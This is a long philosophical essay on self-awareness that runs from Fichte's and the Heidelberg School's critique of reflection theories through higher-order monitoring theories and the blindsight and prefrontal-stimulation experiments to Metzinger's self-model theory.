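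This does not follow, because a creature that was not aware of itself could become so by reflecting and remain the same creature, just as a woman who was not a mother becomes one by giving birth. Henrich would answer that "I" does not name the creature, since there is an "I" only where a subject has already grasped itself. But a defender of the reflection theory has no reason to accept this, because she takes "I" to refer to the creature.

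Henrich then asked how the subject knows that what it has found is itself. He recalled a scene from Goethe's *Faust*, in which Mephistopheles bewitches some drunkards. In Henrich's version, they hold their knives to their own noses, which they take for grapes. They have got hold of themselves without knowing it, and would need somebody else to tell them. Nobody has to tell a person that the thoughts she finds in reflection are her own. This argument also has four steps:

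1. Reflection makes a subject self-aware only if the subject recognises what it finds as itself.
2. To recognise something as oneself, one must find in it something that one already knows to be true of oneself.
3. So a subject that recognises itself in reflection was already acquainted with itself.
4. So reflection cannot be the origin of all self-awareness.

Dews (2025), in *Commemorating Dieter Henrich*, gives the example of someone who glances at the security monitor in a shop and realises that she is the person on the screen. She recognises the hairstyle, the clothes or the gesture she is making, which she could not do unless she already knew something about herself. Her self-awareness therefore cannot all come from the screen. Sydney Shoemaker made a similar argument about seeing oneself in a mirror and extended it to introspection.

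A defender of monitoring can accept this about shop monitors but deny that step 2 holds in general. Winfield's robot never has to pick out its own battery from others, and if a person's introspection likewise reaches only her own states, she doesn't have to recognise them by any feature either. Zahavi replies that it is not enough for one of her states to be about another. She must also be aware of the second state *as* hers, and a mechanism that reaches only her own states doesn't seem to guarantee that.

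Another response is to deny step 1. Armstrong holds that inner perception reveals an ache without assigning it to anyone. He can therefore say that reflection makes a person aware of her ache, and that she recognises herself as its owner later, using concepts she has learned. The circle is a problem for him only if being conscious of an ache requires being conscious of it as one's own.

Sá Pereira (2021), in *Fichte's Original Insight Reviewed*, combines the regress and the circle into a dilemma. Suppose someone asks how I know that I am the object of my own reflection, and I answer that I am the one reflecting. If I know that I am the one reflecting by reflecting again, the same question returns at every stage. If I know it without reflecting, then reflection did not make me aware of myself. The dilemma is valid, but it assumes that I need some way of finding out that I am the one reflecting.

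### Fichte's own answer

In 1794 Fichte wrote that the "I" posits itself absolutely. He meant that the subject and its awareness of itself come into being together, so no subject exists first and then looks back at itself. Ulrich Pothast, a student of Henrich's, asked how anyone could posit herself before she existed. Henrich thought this objection missed Fichte's point, since Fichte's "I" is the act of positing and does not need to exist before it.

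Henrich found a different fault with the formula. An activity can turn back on itself without knowing that it does, as happens throughout living nature. From 1797 Fichte therefore wrote that the "I" posits itself *as* positing itself. In Henrich's reading, the "as" adds this knowledge, which requires the subject both to have a concept of an "I" and to confront itself. With only the concept, it would not be certain that it existed. If it only confronted itself, with no concept of what it was confronting, it would be no better off than the drunkards with their knives. But somebody who takes a thing as something distinguishes herself from the thing, and the thing from what she takes it as, so the new formula brings back some of the division that Fichte wanted to remove.

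In 1801 Fichte described the "I" as an activity with an eye set into it. The seeing now belongs to the activity from the start and guides it, though the two are not identical. Dews observes that this is a metaphor, not the outline of a theory. It also suggests that the "I" has a source it cannot see, which Fichte's later lectures identified with an absolute that he called being or life. This took his account beyond ordinary experience, a step that neither the regress nor the circle requires.

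Not everyone agrees that Fichte gave up the reflection theory. Schick (2021), in *From Being Reflexive to Absolute Reflection*, interprets the absolute "I" of 1794 as a modified version of that theory and defends this version against Henrich.

### What comes before reflection

Henrich and his students, among them Pothast and Konrad Cramer, became known as the Heidelberg School. Their criticism told people what self-awareness is not. In 1970 Henrich tried to state what it is. Like Natorp, he thought that nobody could observe it directly. He therefore worked backwards from the failures of the reflection theory, asking what self-awareness would have to be like to avoid them. Zahavi summarises the result in four features:

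- Consciousness is acquainted with itself. This acquaintance is implicit in the sense that it precedes reflection, but it is actual, and not just an ability to reflect.
- It happens to people and is not something they do, and it involves no relation. A person can try to concentrate or to reflect, but nobody can try to become conscious in the first place.
- It has no ego. Experiences occur in it without an "I" that has them.
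- It is private, because each consciousness has an access to itself that no other consciousness has.

Henrich denied that self-awareness is a relation because he thought that any relation requires two distinct things, and that the circularity came from trying to recognise two things as one. But some relations hold between a thing and itself. For example, everyone is the same height as herself. The circularity is at most an objection to relations in which the subject has to identify its object, so a theory that doesn't require identification could still treat self-awareness as a relation.

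Jean-Paul Sartre, who introduced the term "pre-reflective", wrote this kind of awareness as *conscience (de) soi*. The usual French phrase for self-consciousness, *conscience de soi*, contains the word for "of", which suggests that the self is an object. Sartre put *de* in brackets to show that only grammar required it. He held that a pleasure and the consciousness of it are one thing, so nobody has a pleasure first and becomes conscious of it afterwards.

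Zahavi connects this with mineness. He argues that a person's experience has a "first-personal givenness" that reveals it as her own from the beginning, and that any theory of consciousness has to account for this. Defenders of mineness regard it as the way all the qualities of an experience appear to the person having it, rather than as one more quality, like the sourness of a lemon.

Zahavi supports this by arguing that a person who feels a pain cannot be wrong about whose it is, a point familiar from Wittgenstein's example of the broken arm. This is good evidence that she does not identify an owner, but weaker evidence that the pain has "mineness", a special way of appearing to her as her own. A system that had no need to identify an owner would avoid the mistake whether or not its states had mineness. A critic can say that the pain is hers simply because it occurs in her. The defender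 will answer that her pain hurts her and nobody else, and that she feels this difference. Both accept that only she feels the pain, but they disagree about whether its being hers is part of what she feels.

### With or without an ego

Suppose a man is tasting whisky. He is aware of the whisky, and if Sartre and Henrich are right, he is also aware of tasting it. Philosophers who hold an egological theory add that he is aware that *he* is tasting it, while those who hold a non-egological theory think that at the most basic level there is only an awareness of the tasting. The phenomenologist Aron Gurwitsch drew this distinction in the 1940s and took the non-egological side, as did Sartre and, in 1970, Henrich. Dignāga belongs there too, since he believed in self-aware cognitions but not in a self. Nida-Rümelin's view is egological.

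Zahavi gives the Heidelberg School's reasons for leaving the ego out of its account of original self-awareness. An ego acts, for instance by starting to reflect, whereas original self-awareness comes before anything a person does. Being aware of oneself as an ego also looks very much like being aware of an object, which would bring back the circle. Pothast added that if the ego *has* the experience, then the ego and the experience are different things, and it is hard to see why the ego's awareness of the experience should count as *self*-awareness.

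Henrich kept a role for the ego. He thought we cannot understand how people make decisions, solve problems or wait anxiously for an event without assuming an active principle that organises their consciousness. But he regarded this principle as one way consciousness can be organised, not as its basis. Zahavi objects that the School's arguments depend on a narrow definition of the ego, as either a principle of activity or a separate owner of experiences. If "self" just means the first-personal character of experience, none of these arguments rules it out.

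Manfred Frank, who has defended the Heidelberg position since the 1980s, restated it in 2022. He distinguished two kinds of self-consciousness that he thought philosophers regularly confuse. Egological self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as the "I" that is in some conscious state, and it requires concepts. It failed when the physicist Ernst Mach, boarding an omnibus, took his own reflection for a shabby stranger. Pre-reflective self-consciousness is an anonymous awareness of consciousness, with no information about an ego. A person might express it by saying "it hurts" rather than "I am in pain". Mach still had it, since he was conscious of seeing the shabby man.

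Frank described anonymous self-consciousness as an absence of distinction between subject and object. He therefore denied that it represents anything, even itself, and rejected Uriah Kriegel's theory that a conscious state represents itself. He would not even call anonymous self-consciousness a relation of acquaintance, and he argued that egological self-consciousness depends on the anonymous kind.

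But anonymity is difficult to reconcile with the circle argument, according to which a reflecting subject can recognise an experience as its own only because it already knows itself. If its earlier self-awareness contains no information about whose awareness it is, it is hard to see how that awareness could make the recognition possible. Anyone who accepts that a person can be aware of a pain without being aware of it as hers also accepts Armstrong's point that the question of whose pain it is comes later. The circle argument seems to favour an egological theory, and the School's reasons for rejecting the ego do not remove this problem.

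### Structure without parts

Henrich noticed a similar problem in his own theory soon after he published it. In 1970 he had distinguished consciousness, a medium in which things appear, from the self, an active principle at work within that medium. As Dews explains, this left him unable to say what the self is related to when it knows itself. If it is related only to its own activity, its self-knowledge leaves out consciousness, but if it is related to the medium, which is not a self, it no longer knows *itself*.

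In a lecture soon afterwards, Henrich added a third factor, the idea of a knowing relation to oneself. But merely having this idea does not explain why a person who thinks she is happy cannot be wrong about whom she is thinking of, even though she may be wrong about her mood. Nor does it explain how she is aware of herself as one particular individual among others.

By the end of the 1970s Henrich had concluded that every explanation of self-consciousness would be circular. He now regarded self-consciousness as something basic that philosophers have to accept, like truth. He still thought it must have some ground, but that this ground could not be anything in the world and nobody could fully comprehend it. The arguments against the reflection theory don't support this claim about a ground, because even if nobody can explain self-consciousness without assuming it, we can't infer anything from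 that about where it comes from.

Frank also came to accept that self-awareness has an inner structure. Zahavi reports that Frank and Henrich began to speak of three elements: the anonymous dimension, its acquaintance with itself, and the organisation that an ego gives it. Frank proposed that people can distinguish these elements in thought although none can exist without the others, but he admitted that he could not explain how they form a unity. Sartre had thought that consciousness must contain a slight distance from itself, and he compared it to a mirror that reflects only its own reflecting. He argued that without this distance nobody could experience the passing of time or deceive themselves.

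These concessions change the original claim considerably. If self-awareness has elements, and one of them is an acquaintance with consciousness, then it seems to involve a relation after all, though not between things that could exist apart. Brentano, who held that an act of hearing is also its own secondary object, could agree with much of this. Henrich eventually went further, and by 2019 he had returned to the view that self-consciousness involves an ego and a relation to oneself. He told Frank that his own 1970 theory had been artificial, close to an ad hoc solution. Frank still found that theory attractive and continued to develop it.

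Zahavi shares much of the Heidelberg School's criticism of the reflection theory but thinks that the School's own theory leaves too much out. If the original awareness is perfectly simple, it is unclear how it could give rise to reflection, in which a person stands back from her experience. A theory of momentary self-awareness also cannot explain how someone remembers a past experience as hers. Dignāga started from this kind of memory, but the Heidelberg philosophers say little about it. Zahavi looks for the answer in Husserl's work on time-consciousness, which treats even a present experience as spread over time.

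### Tugendhat's charge

Ernst Tugendhat, who gave the Heidelberg School its name in 1979, thought its members were working on a problem that does not exist. In his view, people know *that* something is the case, for instance that a table is round, and are never conscious of an object on its own. He thought self-awareness was the same sort of knowledge, which a person can express in sentences such as "I know that I am in pain".

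According to Tugendhat, both occurrences of "I" in "I know that I am in pain" refer to whoever is speaking, so the person who knows doesn't have to discover that she is the person in pain. Their identity is as trivial as A = A. In his view, the circle arises only if we treat knower and known as two things that self-awareness has to bring together, and Sá Pereira quotes his verdict that the difficulty results from "the absurdity of the basic approach". Henrich had also blamed ordinary language for making the reflection theory look natural, but he believed that the language concealed a real phenomenon which nobody had yet explained.

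On Tugendhat's positive account, "I" refers to a person whom other people can identify from the outside. Ernst's statement "I am in pain" is true exactly when somebody else who points at him would be right to say "he is in pain". Sá Pereira objects that this leaves out what is special about the first sentence. Both are true in the same circumstances, but Ernst can know the second only by observation or inference. If he saw a wincing man in a mirror and thought "he is in pain", he might be right about himself without realising it. Tugendhat can appeal to the rule that "I" refers to whoever uses it, since a speaker who has mastered the rule knows that he is speaking of himself. But then his grasp of the rule explains this knowledge, rather than the fact that the two sentences are true in the same circumstances.

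Henrich argued in reply that a speaker who says "I am in pain" must know that others will take her to be expressing what she feels, not just making noises. She must therefore imagine them attributing this knowledge to her, and imagine them attributing *that* to her, and so on. This regress doesn't seem to be a problem, because a small child can say that her knee hurts without imagining how anyone will interpret her.

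Zahavi has a better answer. He argues that Tugendhat explains the identity of the knower and the known, which was never the main difficulty, but not the first-personal way in which experiences appear. Tugendhat still treats self-awareness as a relation between a person and a proposition, without explaining why that relation should make anybody aware of herself. This seems right about feelings, but part of Tugendhat's criticism still holds. If a person does not have to identify herself, step 2 of the circle is false, and a defender of monitoring can use that result too.

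Zahavi also asks whether Tugendhat would deny self-awareness to animals and to children who cannot yet say "I". Tugendhat left it unclear whether a creature without language can know that something is the case, and suggested that self-awareness becomes conscious only when somebody puts it into words. Against this, Zahavi cites developmental psychologists who argue that infants experience themselves in several ways from birth. Their work makes it harder to treat language as a requirement for self-awareness. But infants cannot report their experience, so the psychologists have to infer it from behaviour. A monitoring theorist can explain the same behaviour by supposing that an infant's brain keeps track of its own body.

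## Self-awareness as higher-order monitoring

Fichte and Henrich took for granted that people are aware of their experiences and asked how this is possible. Monitoring theorists usually start with experiences that people seem to be unaware of. David Armstrong's example was a long-distance lorry driver who "comes to" and realises that he has driven for miles without noticing. He must have seen the road, because he stayed on it. Armstrong thought that the driver had seen it without being aware of seeing it, and that this further awareness returned when he came to.

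A critic can say the driver was aware of his seeing all along but forgot it immediately. The driver can't settle this, because he has only his memory to rely on. But if people ever perceive or want something without being aware that they do, something is missing in those cases, and monitoring theorists think it is a second state that represents the first.

### Scanners, monitors and thoughts

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), Armstrong described introspection as the brain scanning itself. He compared it to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, which people don't direct the way they direct their eyes. In his account, the scanning is separate from the state it scans, so either can occur without the other. He accepted that people can therefore be wrong about their current mental states.

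William Lycan thought that the brain has many internal monitors, attention mechanisms that relay information about some mental processes to others. In his view, the redness of an after-image consists in what the visual state represents, and it would be there even if no monitor detected it. The monitor explains only why the person is aware of having the after-image.

David Rosenthal proposed that a state is conscious when the person has a thought that she is in that state. He rejected the view that she perceives the state inwardly, because perceiving has sensory qualities of its own. An inner perception of seeing red should therefore add a further quality to the experience, and he could find none. The thought has to occur at roughly the same time as the state, so remembering at lunch that one was annoyed at breakfast doesn't count. It must also seem to her to arise without inference or observation.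 If a therapist persuades a man that he is angry with his brother, the man may believe it without being consciously angry, because he knows that he is relying on the therapist's evidence. If the belief rested only on an inference he was unaware of, his anger could still be conscious.

Having a thought requires concepts, and critics ask whether a baby can think that she is in pain. Rosenthal answers that the concepts can be very crude. He also cites the role of concepts as evidence for his theory. People who learn new words for the flavours of wine begin to notice differences they had missed because, he argues, they can now have more detailed thoughts about their sensations. But the training could equally make the sensations themselves more detailed.

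Rosenthal calls the idea behind these theories the Transitivity Principle. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* supports it with the common-sense claim that nobody regards a feeling as conscious if the person who has it is wholly unaware of it. This seems right, but Dignāga and Sartre could agree, because it shows that a conscious feeling comes with an awareness of the feeling but does not settle whether that awareness is a second state.

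### Copying a belief

Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, describe a self-monitoring routine simple enough for a programmer to build. They assume that a person believes something when a representation of it is stored in a way that gives it the usual causes and effects of a belief. They picture all such representations in a "Belief Box", alongside a "Desire Box" for desires. The Belief Box groups states by what they do and need not correspond to any one place in the brain. Suppose a woman believes that the shop is shut, and somebody asks her what she thinks.

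1. Her Belief Box already contains the representation *the shop is shut*.
2. The question activates the monitoring mechanism, which makes a copy of this representation.
3. The mechanism inserts the copy into a ready-made frame, *I believe that ___*.
4. It places the result, *I believe that the shop is shut*, in the Belief Box.

She now has one belief about the shop and another about herself. The mechanism handles desires similarly. It copies a representation from the Desire Box into the frame *I desire that ___*, and she acquires a belief about what she wants.

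The mechanism can copy a belief without interpreting it. It also doesn't have to identify whose belief it is, because "I" is already part of the frame, just as Winfield's robot doesn't have to identify whose battery is low. This doesn't explain what makes the "I" a way of thinking of herself *as* herself.

Nichols and Stich argue against psychologists such as Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff, who think that people work out their own mental states with the same theory of mind they apply to others. If people had only their own behaviour and background knowledge to go on, they could hardly say what they were thinking while sitting still, yet they can. When people think aloud while multiplying 36 by 24, the steps they describe can be checked against an analysis of the problem. In another experiment, people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order, and then reported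 running through part of the alphabet. Their reaction times correlated with the number of letters they reported. Nichols and Stich argue that if the theory of mind instead has direct access to the contents of the boxes, the theory is not needed to explain how people detect their own mental states.

Gopnik and Meltzoff point out that children begin to pass tests about desires between the ages of three and four, and tests about false beliefs at about four, whether the questions are about themselves or other people. Nichols and Stich reply that some of these parallels between self and other are real but fit both accounts, and that others disappear on closer inspection.

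Mistakes are a more serious problem for a copying mechanism. In one study, people who took a placebo and were told it would cause palpitations tolerated stronger electric shocks, yet most denied that this information had affected them. Nichols and Stich classify this as a mistake in reasoning about the causes of behaviour, and they too think people use a theory of mind for such reasoning. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) cites studies that are harder to explain this way, in which people attribute to themselves current or very recent thoughts that they almost certainly never had. Nichols and Stich can allow for these cases because they accept that the theory of mind also sometimes produces beliefs of the form *I believe that p*. But they don't specify which system prevails when the two disagree, so few observations could count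 against their account.

They also doubt that their mechanism applies to perceptions and sensations, because an ache, unlike a belief, may have no content that can be copied into a sentence. They tentatively propose a further set of monitors for perceptual states, but admit that they have no idea how these would work. So the part of their theory they can spell out covers the woman's belief about the shop but not her stomach-ache.

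### Stopping the regress

The mechanism's output goes back into the Belief Box, where the mechanism could copy it again and produce *I believe that I believe that the shop is shut*. But the mechanism runs only when something activates it, and the woman's belief about her own belief does not depend on the mechanism running again.

Higher-order theorists stop Fichte's regress in the same way. When a woman attends to the coffee she smells, she has an unconscious thought that she is smelling it, and this thought makes the smell conscious. A third state would make the thought conscious too, but usually there isn't one. Rocco Gennaro's *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory* says that awareness of a mental state is introspection only when the awareness is itself conscious, and that ordinary conscious perception involves an unconscious awareness of perceiving.

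This lets monitoring theorists explain Sartre's example of the man counting cigarettes in their own way. He already had an unconscious thought that he was counting, and being asked what he was doing made him conscious of that thought. Sartre would object that an unconscious awareness is no awareness at all. The disagreement is partly about what "awareness" means. If being aware of something means representing it in a way that guides what one says and does, awareness can be unconscious. If it means that the thing appears to somebody, Sartre's objection stands, and Zahavi's question of how one unconscious state could make another conscious remains.

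### Why thinking about a stone doesn't make it conscious

The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated this difficulty by asking why a belief about a mental state should make that state conscious, when a belief about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious. Higher-order theorists usually answer that their theory is about mental states, and a rock isn't one. This gives the right result but doesn't explain why mental states are different. Suppose an implant gave a diabetic immediate knowledge of her blood sugar, with no sense of inferring it. She would represent herself as being in a state that is in fact hers, yet nobody would say that her blood sugar had become conscious.

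Rosenthal has a better reply. The comparison assumes that a state changes internally when it becomes conscious, as a stone does when heated, but he thinks the higher-order thought leaves the state as it was. A woman becomes famous because of what other people think of her, and nothing inside her has to change. Similarly, a person's pain becomes conscious because she thinks of herself as being in pain. In *How Things Seem to Higher-Order Thought Theorists*, Berger defends this view, on which a person's conscious states are the states she seems to herself to be in.

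Goldman could accept all this and still ask why being in a state that one thinks one is in should feel like anything. Rosenthal holds that what an experience is like for somebody is how her mental life appears to her, so explaining the appearance explains the feeling. A phenomenologist will say that an appearance produced by an unconscious thought is only a representation that she is in pain, which a machine might also have. Whether anything remains unexplained depends on whether one accepts that the feeling and the appearance are the same thing. Rosenthal has at least shown that the stone is a poor comparison. But his reply makes the higher-order thought responsible for everything about how the experience feels, which causes trouble when the thought is mistaken.

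### Thoughts about states that do not exist

Dental patients sometimes report pain although the nerve is dead or anaesthetised. Rosenthal thinks they mistake the combination of their fear and the feeling of the drill's vibration for pain. When the dentist explains this, many stop feeling pain in later treatment. In Rosenthal's view, their thoughts misrepresented their sensations, and to them it was exactly as if they were in pain until they heard the explanation.

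If a higher-order thought can misdescribe a sensation, it can presumably also occur without one. Suppose a woman thinks, in the way Rosenthal requires, that she is in pain when she has no pain. His theory implies that she will feel as if she were in pain. Ned Block, among others, asks which of her states is conscious. The pain doesn't exist, and the thought is conscious only if she has another thought about it, which she need not have. So she seems to have a conscious experience but no conscious state.

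Rosenthal replies that there is no sharp line between a higher-order thought about a missing state and one that badly misdescribes an existing state. If someone takes a faint itch for a stabbing pain, the stabbing pain is missing too. He thinks that in both cases the person is in a conscious state in the only sense that matters, because she appears to herself to be in one. His critics answer that the itch is at least a state besides the thought that the theory can call conscious, whereas when the state is missing there is only the thought.

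His defenders disagree about what to give up. Jonah Wilberg proposed that when the state is missing, nothing is conscious, because only an existing state can have the property of being conscious. But this makes the woman's experience depend on something that makes no difference to how things seem to her. Berger's reply to Wilberg, *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*, gives up the assumption that consciousness belongs to states at all. *Phenomenally HOT* instead separates two properties. A state is "state conscious" if a higher-order thought is about it, but the thought itself is "phenomenally conscious", meaning that it makes her experience feel like something. So the empty thought feels like pain, though it is about nothing and no other thought is about it.

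Berger's version seems closest to what Rosenthal wanted, but it changes the original theory. Armstrong proposed that one part of the mind detects another. In Berger's version, a person represents herself as being in a state, and she is usually, but not always, in it. People can't detect something that doesn't exist, but they can represent it, as they do when they think about unicorns. If self-awareness can occur when the represented state doesn't exist, it isn't strictly a relation between two states, though it still involves a subject who represents something.

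Some higher-order theorists argue that such cases happen, citing people with damage to the visual cortex who nevertheless have vivid visual hallucinations. Others hope to rule them out by making the conscious state a part of the thought about it. Nichols and Stich's mechanism would also prevent most of them, since it produces *I believe that p* by copying an existing belief. The result would be wrong only if the mechanism malfunctioned or the belief changed after it was copied.

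### Seeing without knowing that one sees

If awareness of seeing depends on a second state, people should sometimes see equally well but differ in whether they are aware of seeing. The most famous candidate is blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex report that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when experimenters make them guess what is there, they do far better than chance. *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006) reports that some answer correctly more than 80 per cent of the time while believing that they are guessing. Lawrence Weiskrantz, who established the phenomenon, gave his patients what he called "commentary keys". *A little history goes a long way* describes how they made a forced choice and then pressed a key to indicate whether they had seen the stimulus.

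Higher-order theorists say that blindsight patients have visual states but no suitable thoughts about them. But these patients have damage to the visual cortex, so their visual states are probably abnormal too. Experiments in which patients respond with two keys also limit them to two answers. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual findings with a patient known as GR, then obtained results suggesting that her vision was conscious but severely degraded. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose among four answers, from "no experience" to "clear experience". On this reading, the patients see a little, but say they see nothing because they are used to seeing so much more.

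Experiments with another patient, GY, make this harder to believe. Researchers showed weaker stimuli on his normal side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the normal side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers for the blind side, but those bets were less reliable in predicting whether a particular answer was right. This would be expected if he had learned that his guesses were usually good but could not monitor each one. However, the two sides may also have differed in how things looked to him, not only in how well he monitored them.

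Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham created a milder version of blindsight in healthy people so that they would not have to rely on patients. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), they briefly showed a square or a diamond, followed by a second figure, the mask, that fitted around its edges. Participants said which shape had appeared and then whether they had seen it or guessed. They were about as accurate when the mask came 33 milliseconds after the shape as when it came 100 milliseconds after, but with the shorter gap they more often said they had guessed. Brain scans showed that only the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, was more active at the longer gap. Activity in the parietal cortex, further back, was associated with correct answers but did not differ significantly between the two gaps.

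Lau and Passingham concluded that the prefrontal cortex is important for the subjective side of seeing. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeated the behavioural part with 30 students and got the same result, but explained it differently. At the short gap, the shape and the mask fuse into a single image, in which four small black triangles show where the shape must be, so people may have been inferring the shape rather than seeing it. At the long gap, they see the shape itself.

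Jannati and Di Lollo then gave 22 other students only one cue for judging whether a dot was missing from the left or the right of a pattern. The students were equally accurate at gaps of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and equally likely to say that they had seen the target. The same was true at 56 and 112 milliseconds. In a third experiment, 11 students were told to press the "seen" button if they *thought* they had seen the target, instead of only if they had *actually* seen it. This change considerably raised the number of "seen" answers without changing accuracy. In *Absolute and relative blindsight*, Balsdon and Azzopardi also repeated Lau and Passingham's experiment and found that the effect vanished when they used a measure of accuracy free of response bias. These results make it risky to treat the prefrontal activity as the work of a monitor, though they don't show that awareness and accuracy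 always go together.

### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

A brain scan cannot show whether a region is needed for self-monitoring or is just active at the same time. In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis, working with Lau, Passingham and others, tested whether the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is needed by disrupting it with magnetic pulses in 20 healthy people. They gave each side 300 pulses in 20 seconds, which is thought to suppress activity for some minutes. Participants judged shapes before and after the pulses, and rated each view as clear or unclear. The experimenters adjusted the contrast throughout so that everyone got about 75 per cent right.

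Researchers usually measure accuracy in such a task by *d′ = z(H) − z(F)*, where *H* is how often people give a certain answer when it is correct, *F* is how often they give it when it is wrong, and *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Meta-*d′* is the value of *d′* that would fit how well people's ratings separate their right answers from their wrong ones. If meta-*d′* is lower than *d′*, people know less about their own performance than the information behind their answers would allow. After real stimulation, meta-*d′* minus *d′* fell by about 0.4 compared with sham stimulation, while accuracy stayed the same. This looked like good evidence that the region does some of the monitoring.

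Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried twice to reproduce the result. They replaced the sham treatment with real pulses to the top of the head, because pulses to the prefrontal cortex can make the face twitch and participants would notice the difference. In the first experiment, they divided 90 volunteers into five groups and analysed 53 of them. The prefrontal group improved by 0.06 relative to the control group, when a decline of 0.4 was expected. In the second experiment, they analysed 17 of 27 volunteers. None of the 17 both got worse after prefrontal stimulation and stayed stable after the control treatment. Of the seven whose scores changed markedly after prefrontal stimulation, three got worse and four got better. The combined data from both experiments were about three times as likely if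 the stimulation had no effect as if it had the effect that Rounis's team reported.

The teams disagree about the volunteers Bor's team excluded. Most of them had hit or false-alarm rates below 0.05 or above 0.95, where *z* changes very quickly. A rise from 0.50 to 0.54 increases *z* by 0.10, but a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 increases it by 0.68, so one or two answers can greatly alter a person's score. The same rule would have excluded 13 of Rounis's 20 participants.

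When Bor's team put the excluded volunteers back into the first experiment, one measure showed a significant difference, but mainly because the control group had improved. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters argued in 2018 that this was a successful replication, and that their simulations showed the exclusions had not reduced false positives. Bor, Barrett and colleagues replied in *Response to Ruby et al* (2018) that a score that no longer measures what it should must be excluded, whatever its effect on the error rate. They added that the difference disappeared when they calculated meta-*d′* by two other methods. This second point is more persuasive, because a real effect should not depend so heavily on the formula.

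Later studies have not settled the matter. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness*, again found no effect with the original kind of task. They did find one when people judged illusory figures, whose edges the viewer supplies, but only after prefrontal stimulation. They had recruited 20 of the 62 participants required by *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (2022), a registered plan for a similar pair of experiments that was withdrawn in 2022. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* presents evidence that the lateral prefrontal cortex helps people judge how well they perceive faces, based on a comparison between stimulating that region and stimulating an area for touch. But two other teams found that stimulating parts of the prefrontal cortex made people better at judging their own perception. The prefrontal cortex probably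 plays some role in such judgements, but nobody yet knows what each part does.

Brain damage provides a further test. In a study that Bor and colleagues cite, seven patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex were worse than patients with temporal lobe damage at judging their own performance in a perceptual task, but no worse in a memory task. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the brain monitors perception and memory separately, which would fit Lycan's view that there are many monitors. But prefrontal damage only slightly reduces people's ability to detect things consciously, if at all. If a single prefrontal monitor made all visual states conscious, losing it should leave people with something like blindsight. A higher-order theorist can say that the brain compensates for the damage, or that the relevant thoughts occur elsewhere, since neither Armstrong nor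 Rosenthal tied his theory to a particular region.

Some of the prefrontal activity in these experiments may also come from the need to report. When each eye receives a different image, people see the two images alternately. Frässle and colleagues tracked these changes through involuntary eye movements, so participants did not have to report them, and found far less prefrontal activity. Brascamp and colleagues arranged the images so that people did not notice the changes, and found no prefrontal response. Bor and colleagues treat both results as evidence against a prefrontal role in consciousness, but a higher-order theorist would also expect the second result, because the participants were unaware of the changes.

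Proponents of rival theories of consciousness have begun to design experiments together, agreeing in advance on which results would count against each theory. The largest of these experiments, published by the Cogitate consortium in 2025, had 256 participants. It compared integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a kind of causal integration within a system, with global workspace theory, which explains it by the sharing of information across the brain. The University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* reports that the results challenged both theories, and that one of integrated information theory's key predictions failed. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* counts higher-order theories among the four that dominate the field, but Cogitate did not test them.

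### Two states, but perhaps no object

Experiments on confidence and visibility can help show whether a person's awareness of her states depends on a process separate from those states. If it does, experience and the awareness of it are distinct, contrary to what Śāntarakṣita and Sartre thought. A phenomenologist could reply that the experimenters had found the process people use to judge their experience when asked about it, and that the experience was aware of itself before anyone asked.

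Even if a monitoring theory is correct, the experience might not be an object *for* the person who has it. When she looks at a tree, she is aware of it as distinct from her looking. But in Rosenthal's view, when she smells coffee, she is aware of smelling it through a thought she doesn't notice, so she has nothing to distinguish the smelling from. Rosenthal can therefore accept the phenomenologists' description of what basic self-awareness is like and still explain it by one state directed at another. Zahavi would answer that an unnoticed thought cannot account for the way an experience is given to her as her own. Both philosophers would expect the same button presses from a participant asked whether she saw a square.

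## Self-awareness as the content of a self-model

Higher-order theorists hold that a person's brain represents some of her mental states. Self-model theorists add that it represents her as a whole, and some of them think that this representation is all there is to the self. In *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, Thomas Metzinger (2004) claims that there are no selves, only human organisms whose brains build models of those organisms. What people call "the self" is the content of such a model. If he is right, Hume could not have found a self behind his perceptions, and nobody will ever observe the knower as an object, because no knower of that kind exists.

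### A model of oneself

A person's self-model represents things like the position of her limbs, her mood and her thoughts. Some of it may be unconscious. Metzinger calls the conscious part the phenomenal self-model. It is the brain's best estimate of her current state, so changing the evidence changes how she experiences herself. After some time in space, for example, astronauts tend to lose their sense of which end of their body is up. A colleague can restore it by touching the sole of an astronaut's foot, or reverse it by tapping the astronaut on the head.

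Metzinger takes another example from the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran. A patient, Philip, had a phantom left arm that he had been unable to move for years. Ramachandran stood a mirror upright in a box, so that the reflection of Philip's right hand appeared where his left hand would have been. When Philip tried to move both arms together, he felt the phantom move, even at the elbow, but it froze again when he closed his eyes. Since there was no left arm, Metzinger concludes that what moved was Philip's self-model.

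He explains mineness in the same way. A thought, a feeling or a limb seems to be mine when my brain has included it in the model. If this process fails, people should have thoughts or movements that seem to come from somebody else. Some people with schizophrenia do say that another person has put thoughts into their minds. After a stroke in the tissue connecting the two halves of her brain, a 68-year-old woman woke several times to find her left hand choking her. She said it was as if someone "from the moon" were controlling it.

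These cases are awkward for the view that every experience presents itself as one's own. Zahavi could answer that an inserted thought still appears to the patient, who denies only that she produced it. This answer seems to fit the woman too, because on Metzinger's own reading she still felt that the moving arm was hers. The cases are good evidence that the sense of doing something depends on a process that can break down, but weaker evidence that mineness depends on one.

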